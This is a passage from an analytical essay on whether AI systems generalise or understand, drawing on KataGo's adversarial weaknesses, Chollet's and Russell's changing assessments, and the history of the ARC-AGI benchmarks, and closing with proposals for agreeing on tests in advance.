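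The Sokoban agent, whose planned routes faded over long distances, shows that a network can have a general method with a limited range. Neither "understanding only particular situations" nor "full understanding" describes this agent well, because it had a general method but failed when a corridor was one row longer. The chess network's forgotten puzzles are even harder to classify, because the network found the winning idea and then played a different move.

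### Breadth and scale

Many people in AI expect these failures to disappear as systems grow and train on more varied material. The results of 2026 give them a strong case. Language models have proved famous conjectures, learned unfamiliar games and outperformed a specialist robot policy on that policy's own tasks. A system that could handle only situations like those in its training could not do all this, unless "like" is defined so loosely that it covers almost everything.

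Critics can respond by pointing to the failed defences of KataGo. It remained vulnerable to new attacks after training on extra ring positions, after nine rounds of adversarial training, and with a different type of network. These serious failures are evidence against the idea that more practice of the same kind is enough. But all the defended programs trained only on Go, so the failures do not show whether a system that had also learned about counting, loops and geometry from other sources would misjudge a ring.

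The successes of language models, by contrast, show only what broad training can achieve on problems that nobody chose in order to defeat a particular model. Broad training could therefore greatly improve altered-task and cross-task generalisation and still leave rare weaknesses for an attacker to find.

A model can also score well on a test because it was trained for that test, without getting better at anything else. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, acknowledges that even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles become vulnerable to overfitting once developers gather training data aimed at them.

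### How Chollet and Russell have shifted

Chollet has changed his assessment of AI systems more clearly than the other critics, though his definition of intelligence has stayed much the same. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7% on his first test, ARC-AGI-1, within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that no GPT model had before, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

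He soon qualified this in another remark collected by Willison, from January 2025, which described ARC-AGI-1 as the simplest possible test of the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. He wrote that a system that passes has some of that ability and no longer relies purely on memorised skill, but that passing reveals rather little about how close the system is to human intelligence.

Later that year Chollet (2025) said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his similar view that the pursuit of ever larger models blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence. He expects progress from systems that adapt to new problems as they arise.

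These statements are consistent, because Chollet accepts that some systems built on neural networks can handle new tasks but denies that larger pretraining gave them that ability. His position no longer supports step 5 in its strong form, since he grants that at least one deep learning system has gone beyond the situations it was trained on.

In 2016, after AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol, Russell told the Future of Life Institute, in *the human dethroning continues*, that the core techniques of deep learning were "surprisingly powerful". Seven years later, having helped to find out how fragile those techniques were, he warned against hasty claims of superhuman intelligence. His emphasis had changed, but the two views are consistent, because a technique can be both powerful and fragile.

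### Agreeing on a test beforehand

The last objection is that "understanding" comes in degrees, and that people can argue about it for ever unless they agree in advance on what would count. Even within Go, whether Shin or KataGo understands the game better depends on how much weight one gives to different abilities. Morse thinks Shin read out sequences of moves better than KataGo in their match, and that KataGo's great advantage was its judgement of the resulting positions.

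The ARC tests are the most serious attempt to settle such questions by measurement. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) traces their history up to the launch of the third version, and that history shows how hard it is to keep a standard fixed.

| Test | Introduced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Scores stayed below 20% until 2024, when o3 reached 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03% under tight computing limits |
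| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Scores rose from under 1% to 99.9% within the year |

The first two tests use puzzles in which the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The second version made the puzzles harder after o3's success, and the third replaced them with games. In March 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* described the third version as the only general test of its kind that AI had not yet mastered, which remained true for only a few months.

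Critics of the sceptics say that replacing tests as AI improves is moving the goalposts. ARC Prize says its benchmarks have to advance as AI does, because they are meant to measure the remaining gap between current systems and people. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Replacing old tests is reasonable for measuring that gap. But a series of tests in which failure counts heavily against a system and success counts for little can never show that a system understands anything. Anyone who uses such tests to argue that machines do not understand should also say what result would change their mind.

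*On the Measure of Intelligence* concedes that a program might use shortcuts to solve ARC's test puzzles without intelligence, and that ARC did not measure how far those puzzles lay from its training puzzles. Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on that distance. Unless it is measured, a high score could come from generalising a long way or from generalising a short way many times.

Tseng and colleagues' standard of human-robustness fits the Go argument better. It requires that an ordinary player could never do reliably better by taking over from the system. The standard is explicit, concerns the worst case and specifies a comparison with humans, and KataGo fails it. But it is one-sided. If KataGo took over from a professional at almost any point in an even game, it would usually do better, and few people would say this shows that the professional does not understand Go.

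Wu's view that people learn the idea behind ring positions from a few examples, while networks need a great many, comes from long experience with both. It is probably correct, but he offers no experiment that measures either number. To test it, researchers could show beginners and a trained network the same small number of ring positions, then ask both to judge new rings chosen by somebody else. They would need to fix the number of examples, the new shapes and the passing score before anyone saw the results.
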